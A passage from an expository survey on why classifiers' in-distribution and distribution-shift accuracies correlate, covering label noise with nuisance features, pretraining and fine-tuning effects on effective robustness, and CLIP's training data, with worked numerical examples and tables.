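Several checks make it unlikely that the subsets are flukes. Random subsets of the same sizes kept the strong positive correlation. The correlation was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so the method isn't just collecting hard or mislabelled images. The images least like the training data, according to CLIP's features, also often gave a positive correlation. The negative correlations weakened but did not disappear when the models used for selection and for testing came from different architecture families.

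A negative correlation can occur even when better models lose very little accuracy. Suppose the better of two models in-distribution scores one point lower than the other on 77% of the shifted examples and 20 points higher on the remaining 23%. Its overall shifted accuracy is then about 3.8 points higher. A correlation of −0.3 is also weak, with an R² of only 0.09. The shares in the table therefore show how much of the shifted data can have a slight negative trend, but not how much accuracy better models lose.

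It is also less certain that spurious features are the cause. In the X-ray subset, the condition labeled "Pleural Other" was more common than in the full test set (68% against 61%), and the mix of patients by sex and race differed too. These differences suggest that the subset has some medical or demographic meaning, but they don't identify a feature that misled the models. For the photograph datasets, Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe what distinguished the selected images. The answers included "motion blur" and "extreme weather conditions", but the researchers found the descriptions neither consistent nor robust.

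Vision-language models not trained on these tasks showed a positive correlation on the selected examples, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17, as would be expected if the negative trends came from features specific to the training data. But Salaudeen and colleagues warn against concluding that such models are robust, because both test sets may have been equally unfamiliar to the models, or the models may have seen both during training.

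Three studies of Camelyon17 found three different patterns. Miller and colleagues found no line, Teney and colleagues found a downward trend within single networks, and Salaudeen and colleagues found a positive correlation (which they define as anything above 0.3) across 944 models on each hospital's full set of slides. The studies differed far more in their models than in their slides, which fits the two-feature model's prediction that the sign of the correlation depends on how the tested models vary.

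Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a feature can be spurious even if using it improves accuracy on the shifted data as a whole. A social bias, such as a link between occupation and gender, may be present in both the training and the test data, and a model that relies on it will score well on average but fail the people who don't fit the pattern. Salaudeen and colleagues are less consistent about how far their findings undermine the linear trend. In one version of their abstract they write that the positive correlation is "often" an artefact of pooling different examples, but in the conference version only that it "can be" one. The evidence supports the weaker claim, since on the sketches they found a negative correlation in only 6% of the data.

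## Label noise combined with nuisance features

Spurious features mislead a classifier because they predict the label during training. Features that carry no information about the label can also make the trend negative if some training labels are wrong. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave a theory of this effect for linear classifiers and produced negative trends on two image datasets by adding wrong labels.

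### How a classifier memorises a wrong label

If someone labels a photograph of a cat "dog", the core features still indicate a cat. A classifier can fit the wrong label only by using nuisance features, the details peculiar to that photograph. On fresh in-distribution data, the weights on these features add a little random noise to the classifier's scores. Theorists call this benign overfitting when it increases error only slightly. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) explains that the resulting changes to the classifier lie mostly in directions that contribute little to average error. A distribution shift can increase the error from those directions.

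In this invented example, the label y is +1 or −1. Two core features each have mean y and variance 1, and 100,000 independent nuisance features have mean 0. A training set of 1,000 examples is enough to learn one core feature, and a set of 4,000 is enough to learn both and average them. In each set, 10% of the labels are wrong.

To memorise a wrong label, a classifier adds a small multiple of that example's nuisance features to its weights, enough to move the example's score 4 units towards the wrong label. With so many features, different examples' nuisance features are nearly perpendicular, so each change hardly affects the other examples' scores. The classifier can fit more than 99% of the wrong labels this way. On a fresh input, k memorised labels add noise of variance 16k/100,000 to the score, which is 0.016 for 100 wrong labels and 0.064 for 400.

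The shift leaves the core features unchanged and moves every nuisance feature by 0.03 of its standard deviation, in whichever direction lowers the classifier's score. These moves lower the score by a total of 0.96 for the classifier with 100 memorised labels and 1.91 for the one with 400.

| Classifier | Training examples | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the nuisance features | 1,000 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
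| Ignores the nuisance features | 4,000 | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Memorises the wrong labels | 1,000 | 83.9% | 74.5% |
| Memorises the wrong labels | 4,000 | 90.8% | 55.6% |

With 4,000 examples, memorising lowers accuracy by 1.3 points in-distribution and by more than 36 points after the shift. For the two classifiers that ignore the nuisance features, shifted accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy. It falls for the two that memorise, because the larger training set provides more information about the core features but also contains more wrong labels.

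Memorising lowers in-distribution accuracy more when there are fewer nuisance features. With 3,000 nuisance features instead of 100,000, the last classifier's in-distribution accuracy would be about 73%. Similarly, *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that nearly all results on benign overfitting in neural networks require many more dimensions than training examples.

The direction of the shift matters just as much. If each nuisance feature moved by the same amount in a random direction, the moves would almost cancel, and the last classifier would still score 90.8%. The same cancellation produces the line in the Gaussian class model. A shift that is not directed against a classifier can still lower its accuracy if it makes the nuisance features much more variable. Multiplying their standard deviations by five would reduce the accuracy of the two memorising classifiers to 80.1%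 and 75.5%, again a falling trend.

### The lower bound on shifted error

Sanyal and colleagues' theorem concerns a linear classifier that predicts +1 when its score is positive. The shift adds a random displacement to the nuisance features. Suppose that the classifier gives nonzero weight to m nuisance features, and that

- each of these weights has an absolute value between τ and M
- the average displacement, weighted by the absolute weights, is at least g in the direction that lowers the score
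- the displacements of different features are independent, with random parts no more prone to extremes than a normal variable of standard deviation σ
- positive scores are at most c, where c is less than τgm.

The bound then follows in three steps.

1. On average, the shift lowers the score by at least τgm.
2. The random parts partly cancel, so their sum has a spread of at most σM√m.
3. An input with a positive score of at most c keeps its predicted class only if the random parts make up the difference, τgm − c. A standard tail inequality limits the probability of this.

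For each such input,

probability that the prediction changes ≥ 1 − exp(−(τgm − c)² / (2mσ²M²))

With τ = 0.1, M = 0.3, g = σ = 0.25 and c = 1, the bound is 11% for 50 nuisance features, 86% for 100 and 99.9% for 200. The average fall in the score grows in proportion to m, but the random spread grows only in proportion to √m.

| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The core features alone determine the correct label, and the shift leaves them unchanged | A changed prediction may be a correction, or a change in the core features may offset the damage |
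| Nuisance weights are at least τ | With weights near zero, the shift hardly changes the score |
| Nuisance weights are at most M | One large weight can dominate, and that feature's random displacement may cancel the rest |
| The shift opposes the weights (g > 0) | The score stays the same on average, or rises and protects positive predictions |
| Displacements are independent | Random parts that move together don't average out |
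| Positive scores are small | Inputs far from the decision boundary keep their class |

The theorem covers only inputs with positive scores. A shift that lowers every score makes the classifier more likely to be right on negative examples, so in a balanced task it can push accuracy towards 50% but not to zero. In the worked example, the last classifier is right on about 11% of the shifted positive examples and nearly all the negative ones.

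A corollary depends only on the share of inputs with small scores, so the other inputs can have any score. It also allows a mixture of shifts that lower scores and shifts that raise them. As printed, it applies the larger of the two classes' shares to both kinds of shift. This overstates the damage, because raising a score can't turn a positive prediction negative. The reasoning works if each kind of shift is paired with the class it harms.

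### Where the nuisance weights come from

The theorem starts from a classifier that already has nuisance weights and doesn't involve label noise. Sanyal and colleagues add a separate result for linear regression that fits every noisy label with the smallest possible weights. This result assumes one core feature and more features than training examples. If reproducing the label flips from the nuisance features alone requires large weights, at least one nuisance weight in the fitted model is also large. The corresponding bound is much smaller when the labels are clean.

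The second result shows only that one weight is large, while the theorem requires every nonzero nuisance weight to be at least τ. This gap is probably not serious, because Step 1 needs only a large sum of absolute weights, which many small weights can supply, as in the worked example.

A model can also put weight on nuisance features when every label is correct. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) studies this in linear regression. Any predictor that is a weighted sum of training examples, such as one trained by gradient descent from zero, carries over some of those examples' nuisance features. In the paper's simplest case, there is a single training example, with 1,000 nuisance features and a core feature that has 100 times the variance of each. The best such predictor has a squared error of 0.09, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. But shifting the nuisance features by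 about a ninth of their typical combined length, in the direction of the predictor's nuisance weights, changes the prediction by a full standard deviation of the label. A shift of the same length in a random direction typically changes it by about 0.03 standard deviations.

Neural networks may acquire such weights in another way. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows theoretically that two-layer networks can learn features uncorrelated with the label alongside predictive features, and then fail under distribution shift.

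### Experiments with and without wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues simulated data with one core feature and 299 nuisance features. They trained ℓ₁-penalized logistic regressions, by default on 300 examples with 20% of the labels flipped, and tested them on clean labels. More training data raised in-distribution accuracy whether or not the training labels were noisy. Shifted accuracy rose with more data when the training labels were clean and fell when they were noisy. The two accuracies were therefore positively correlated without noise and almost inversely correlated at high noise rates.

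This simulation tests the theorem under conditions that favour it. The shift moved each nuisance feature by 0.25, about 0.8 of its standard deviation, in the direction opposite to the sign of the trained classifier's weight on that feature. Each classifier was therefore tested on a shift chosen to lower its own accuracy, whereas an ordinary scatter plot uses one shifted test set for all classifiers. The negative trend persisted when the shift was up to about 45 degrees from the worst direction, and gradually became positive at larger angles.

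A shift aimed at one classifier can also harm others that memorised the same wrong labels. In the worked example, if the larger training set contains the smaller one and the shift opposes the weights learned from the larger set, the classifier trained on 1,000 examples would score about 81% on the shifted data, and the other would score 55.6%.

Sanyal and colleagues ran an image test on Colored MNIST, in which the task is to tell digits below 5 from the rest and each digit's colour is partly related to its label. They trained three-layer networks of widths from 16 to 2,048 until the networks fitted every training label. The correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on shifted data was positive when 0% or 15% of the labels were wrong and negative at 20% and 25%.

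The second image experiment used satellite photographs from FMoW, reduced to five classes. In 90% of the training images, the class matched a particular region of the world. The team fine-tuned about 400 pretrained ResNets and DenseNets with different widths, learning rates and weight penalties. In the noisy versions, they corrupted each label with probability 0.5.

| Training labels | Networks fit every label | Region linked to class | Correlation between the accuracies |
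|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Yes | Yes | Negative |
| Clean | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy | No | Yes | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |
| Noisy | – | No | Almost zero |

In the controls, neither the spurious link to region nor label noise without memorisation was enough to reverse the trend. In the last row, noise without the spurious link removed the positive trend but did not reverse it, which is hard to explain with nuisance features alone. Sanyal and colleagues argue that networks learn easy spurious features first and then treat the harder core features as nuisance. The image experiments are therefore better evidence for a combination of noise and spurious features than for the linear theorem, in which nuisance features carry no information about the label.

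### Why noise can increase reliance on spurious features

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, offer a theory of label noise combined with nuisance features. They compare two linear classifiers that both fit every noisy label, one using core features and the other using spurious features. Let a share η of the n training labels be wrong, and let the spurious feature match the true label in a share s of the examples.

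- The core classifier must memorise the ηn wrong labels.
- The spurious classifier must memorise every example whose given label conflicts with the spurious feature, which is a share (1 − s)(1 − η) + sη.

The core classifier memorises n(1 − s)(1 − 2η) fewer examples than the spurious one. With n = 1,000 and s = 99%, that is 10 fewer if the labels are clean but only 5 fewer if a quarter are wrong. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, so if the core features need larger weights than the spurious ones, noise can make it favour the spurious classifier.

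This saving grows with n, so more data should reduce the harm, and it did in Qiao and Low's simulation. Sanyal and colleagues found the opposite, but they studied a different shift. Qiao and Low changed how often the spurious feature matches the label and did not change the nuisance features. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulation, the shift acted on the nuisance weights, which grow as the model memorises more labels.

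Label noise also considerably reduced the accuracy of pretrained networks. When Qiao and Low corrupted 10% of the training labels, the accuracy of networks trained in the ordinary way on the group they classified worst fell from 86.7% to 61.4% on Waterbirds and from 88.1% to 63.1% on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces. These figures show a loss of accuracy but don't establish a negative trend across models.

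### How common the conditions are

Wrong labels are common. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-annotated ImageNet's validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect and a third of the images showed objects from more than one class. For the training images, *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites a check in which a model's predictions were consistent with about 90% of the labels. The 12% error rate and the roughly 10% disagreement rate are both below the 20% label noise at which the Colored MNIST trend reversed, and far below the 50% used for the satellite images.

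ImageNet models still show some of the closest linear trends reported, so wrong labels at this rate don't generally reverse the trend. One reason may be that human errors are easier to fit than random ones, since people are more likely to confuse two similar snakes than a snake and a teapot. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, found that networks trained on human labelling errors were less vulnerable to adversarial examples than those trained with the same rate of random errors.

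The other conditions are harder to check. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images but only 3,072 numbers per image, so a linear classifier on the pixels couldn't fit arbitrary labels, although large networks can. Whether networks do memorise depends on their training. Qiao and Low observed less memorisation on Waterbirds, even with a strong spurious correlation, and suggest that pretraining and data augmentation reduce it because the networks then need fewer training steps.

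The shift must also affect the memorised directions. For example, the blur that helped Mallinar and colleagues' linear models may have removed details the models had used for memorising.

Later work treats the reversal as established. For example, *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) lists it among the known consequences of label noise under distribution shift. But the direct evidence is still limited to one simulation with shifts aimed at each classifier and two image datasets with artificial label noise and a built-in spurious feature.

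## Models trained on other data

Few models lie clearly above the ImageNet lines. Taori and colleagues found in 2020 that the main exceptions among accurate models were trained on much more data than the ImageNet training set contains, although some models trained on extra data stayed on the line. A theory of the line should explain why some models trained on extra data lie above it and others don't.

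Developers usually pretrain such a model on a large dataset and then fine-tune it by training it further on the task's own data. A model used without fine-tuning is called zero-shot. Researchers call the task's own distribution "in-distribution" for both kinds of model, so the CIFAR-10 test images count as in-distribution even for a model trained only on ImageNet.

### What the accounts predict

Miller and colleagues point out that, in the Gaussian class model, pretraining data may contain information about the shift direction Δ. With the parameters of their simulation, weights with a component of 0.03 along Δ would raise the shifted accuracy of a classifier with 90% in-distribution accuracy from 82% to 91%, while barely reducing its in-distribution accuracy. Pretrained classifiers that all had this component would form a second line, parallel to the first. If the size of the component varied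 among them, they would scatter.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, while OpenAI's zero-shot CLIP models lose about 6. At 75% accuracy on ImageNet, a typical ImageNet model would therefore score about 63% on ImageNetV2, and a CLIP model about 69%. The ImageNet model would need about 80% on ImageNet to reach 69% on ImageNetV2. Difficulty models can describe this gap only with a second skill, and they don't predict which training data will provide that skill.

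According to the shared-errors argument, a new model can deviate from the line because its errors differ from those of earlier models or because it reveals a larger shift. Mania and Sra guessed that CLIP deviated because its errors were different, and the dominance probabilities that Andreassen and colleagues later measured support this guess.

In the ridge theory, new features have their own κ/γ and μ, so pretrained models should follow a new curve. If pretraining covers directions missing from the task's training data, μ should move towards 1, which helps the most accurate models most.

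### Fine-tuned and zero-shot models in 2021

Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet models on three tasks. Pretraining raised in-distribution and shifted accuracy on all three. On CIFAR-10.2 and the FMoW satellite images, the fine-tuned models stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch. On the iWildCam wildlife photos, they followed a different, more robust trend, which also depended on the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

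The first two results count against a simple reading of the ridge theory, because pretraining changes a network's features and so should change its curve. The Gaussian account is consistent with all three results, but only if ImageNet contains information about new camera traps and none about later satellite images. Miller and colleagues suggest this could be because ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which may help with a newly placed camera but not with satellite images, which are always taken from above.

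Miller and colleagues also applied ImageNet models to enlarged CIFAR-10 images without fine-tuning, allowing only answers that matched the ten classes. These zero-shot models formed another line, closer to the diagonal but still below it. Since the models had trained on neither test distribution, the researchers infer that part of the usual drop comes from training on CIFAR-10, and part from CIFAR-10.2 being harder for current methods. Two zero-shot CLIP models lay between the two lines.

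### Why effective robustness fades during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues tested networks after every pass through the fine-tuning data. On CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the effective robustness of pretrained networks rose to a peak, then gradually disappeared, even as accuracy on both the original and shifted test sets kept improving. Networks trained from scratch had no significant effective robustness at any stage. Miller and colleagues' fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models may have been on the line because they had already passed the peak in effective robustness.

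Larger networks and larger, more varied pretraining sets gave higher peaks in effective robustness. Training on standard ImageNet between pretraining on a larger version and fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 lowered the peak by about one point. Fine-tuning on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images gave higher effective robustness than fine-tuning on the 5,000 easiest, but both gave lower final accuracy than fine-tuning on 5,000 random images.

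Forgetting the pretraining task doesn't seem to cause the loss of effective robustness during fine-tuning. A ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% after it was fine-tuned to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept its ImageNet accuracy at 63%, but preserved no more of its effective robustness than fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 alone.

A change in features is another possible explanation, and LeJeune and colleagues attributed the dips in their digit experiment to one. But Andreassen and colleagues saw much the same behaviour whether they trained the whole network or only its last layer, which leaves the features fixed. Similarly, zero-shot CLIP had high effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but a linear classifier trained for ImageNet on CLIP's features had none.

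The Gaussian account offers a simple explanation that works with fixed features. Let p be the pretrained weights, and suppose fine-tuning adds s · q, where q depends only on in-distribution data. In high dimensions, q has almost no component along Δ, so the advantage from p stays the same in absolute size. But the weight vector grows longer, so the advantage shrinks relative to its length. If p and q are perpendicular unit vectors, the distance above the line in probits is divided by √(1 + s²).

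The example below again uses the simulation's parameters. The pretrained weights have a component of 0.01 along Δ and score 73.6% in-distribution, while q alone would score 94.3%.

| Fine-tuning weight s | In-distribution accuracy | Line's value | Shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 67.1% | 72.6% | 5.5 points |
| 1 | 94.1% | 86.3% | 88.6% | 2.3 points |
| 3 | 95.5% | 88.3% | 89.3% | 1.0 point |

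Accuracy rises on both in-distribution and shifted data while effective robustness falls, as in the experiments. The example starts from weights that can already do the task, like those of zero-shot CLIP. A network with a new last layer starts near chance accuracy, so its effective robustness has to rise before it can fall.

The other accounts mostly describe the loss of effective robustness without explaining it. A difficulty model can fit the loss only if the second skill declines as the first improves. Andreassen and colleagues suggest that effectively robust networks have a different scale of difficulty from ordinary ones. The shared-errors argument requires the network's errors to become more like those of other models, but gives no reason why they would. The large pretrained ResNet's errors did change in this way, but CLIP's errors were still unusual after it lost its effective robustness.

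The same ResNet kept some effective robustness on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-R, which contains artworks and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The Gaussian example is consistent with this if pretraining initially helped more with those shifts, because the same fraction of a larger advantage would remain.

### Why the advantage lasts on iWildCam

On iWildCam, the advantage persisted. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned networks for 12 passes, and the networks stayed around the pretrained models' line throughout. The team then varied the pretraining data to see what raised the line. They measured performance by macro F1, which gives rare species as much weight as common ones.

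| Pretraining data | Effect on the iWildCam line |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ImageNet images | About the same as training from scratch |
| 25,000 ImageNet images | Clearly above training from scratch |
| ImageNet's animal classes or its object classes | Same robustness from either |
| ImageNet with 5 broad labels instead of 1,000 | Lower, but still above training from scratch |
| Computer-generated fractals | Above training from scratch, but well below photographs |
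| 150,000 images from the image generator Stable Diffusion | About the same as 150,000 photographs |
| CLIP's data, up to 400 million images | Same line as ImageNet |

The quantity of pretraining data mattered most, and its subject had little effect. Photographs of objects may well teach a network about viewpoints, as Miller and colleagues' conjecture requires, but fractals presumably can't, so some of the benefit must come from more general features. The ridge theory's prediction of a new curve fits iWildCam better than CIFAR-10, but the theory doesn't explain why CLIP and ImageNet models share that curve.

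*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) concludes from logistic regression and experiments on several shifts that pretraining can help a model extrapolate beyond its fine-tuning data but doesn't correct biases in those data. Linear models suggest why. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of training inputs to the weights, so the weights keep their pretrained values in any direction in which the fine-tuning inputs have no component. Fine-tuning can overwrite them in the other directions. Weight decay would shrink the weights even where fine-tuning otherwise leaves them unchanged, which may be why it affected the iWildCam line.

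On this view, the iWildCam benefit lasts because new camera traps require extrapolation, and the ImageNetV2 benefit fades because a rebuilt test set requires little extrapolation. But this explanation classifies the shifts after the results are known. Satellite images from later years might also seem to require extrapolation, and Ramanujan and colleagues leave open why pretraining doesn't change the line for those images.

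A comparison on CelebA, a face dataset with a spurious correlation, fits the second half of the rule. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tests generative classifiers, which model what the inputs of each class look like and choose the class that fits best. A ResNet-50 pretrained on 1.2 million ImageNet images did better than one trained from scratch, but had less effective robustness than a generative classifier trained only on CelebA. A different way of learning can therefore also move a model off the line without extra data.

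### Which part of CLIP's training matters

CLIP differs from ordinary ImageNet models in its data, its use of captions and its contrastive loss, which rewards matching each image to its own caption. To separate the effects of these differences, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images and trained CLIP-style models on the pairs. These models followed roughly the same trend as models trained on class labels for the same images, so captions alone did not raise the trend line.

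Fang and colleagues then removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of 15 million captioned Flickr photos on which CLIP does gain robustness. They trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP, and its effective robustness was similar. Other contrastive methods trained on ImageNet gained little or no effective robustness. They conclude that the training distribution is the main cause, but their experiments don't identify which of its properties matter.

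Much of CLIP's accuracy on drawings and other renditions comes from having seen such images in training. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, sorted images from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, into photographs and renditions. They trained CLIP models on equally large sets of these images and filtered the tests so that each contained only photographs or only renditions.

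| 57 million training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

This is the clearest support for the Gaussian account's prediction, because the renditions carry information about the shift and most of the benefit disappears without them. On most rendition tests, the photograph-only models did about 40% as well as models trained on random samples, at every training-set size from 4 million to 57 million. But they kept CLIP's usual effective robustness on shifted photographs such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, so exposure to renditions can't explain that part of the advantage.

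Including the test style in the training data isn't always enough either. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained CLIP on controlled mixtures of styles. More varied mixtures improved accuracy on unseen styles. But models trained on some classes in the test style often did slightly worse on the remaining classes than models trained without that style. This may be because the style became a spurious feature for the classes shown in it.

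### What "in-distribution" means when training data are broad

Effective robustness depends on which test set is on the horizontal axis. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC. When accuracy on ImageNetV2 was plotted against accuracy on ImageNet, the YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models' line, but the order reversed when the horizontal axis was accuracy on held-out YFCC images.

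The Gaussian class model reproduces this reversal. Suppose two training distributions have class centres μ₁ and μ₂ and the same round noise, and the shifted centre is a₁μ₁ + a₂μ₂. Each probit is proportional to the component of the relevant centre along θ, so

shifted probit = a₁ · (probit on test set 1) + a₂ · (probit on test set 2)

Let a₁ = a₂ = 0.5. A model with probits of 1 and 0.6 scores 84% on the first test set and 73% on the second, and another model has these two scores swapped. Both score 79% on the shifted data. When shifted accuracy is plotted against accuracy on only one of the test sets, the model with the lower score on that set seems more robust. With both test sets as axes, the two models lie on the same plane. A difficulty model with two skills also gives a plane if the two tests depend on the skills in different proportions.

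Shi and colleagues found that, on logit axes, accuracy on shifted data is close to a linear function of ImageNet accuracy and LAION accuracy together. For models trained on ImageNet, LAION or both, adding LAION accuracy as the second predictor raised R² from 0.216 to 0.982 on ImageNet-R and from 0.281 to 0.937 on ImageNet-Sketch. It also reduced the LAION models' average effective robustness across four shifted sets from 6.0 points to zero. The increases in R² are probably too large to be explained only by the fact that adding a predictor can never worsen a fit.

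Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more effectively robust than ordinary classifiers. That conclusion depends on what one wants to measure. LAION contains renditions, so its held-out images probably do too, and adjusting for accuracy on them removes some of the advantage that exposure to renditions provides. Separately trained CLIP models that they had not used to fit the plane were 39.8 points above the ImageNet line on ImageNet-R and still 7.5 points above the plane, so the plane did not account for the whole advantage.

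A test set that is shifted relative to ImageNet may not be shifted relative to web-scale training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) note in *LAION-C* that recent models score close to the maximum on the older ImageNet variants, possibly because their training data contained similar distortions. The paper introduces six new distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained on LAION. These were hard for the models of the time, but the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers.

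Shi and colleagues' method requires a test set for each training distribution, so researchers can't apply it directly to models whose developers keep their training data private.
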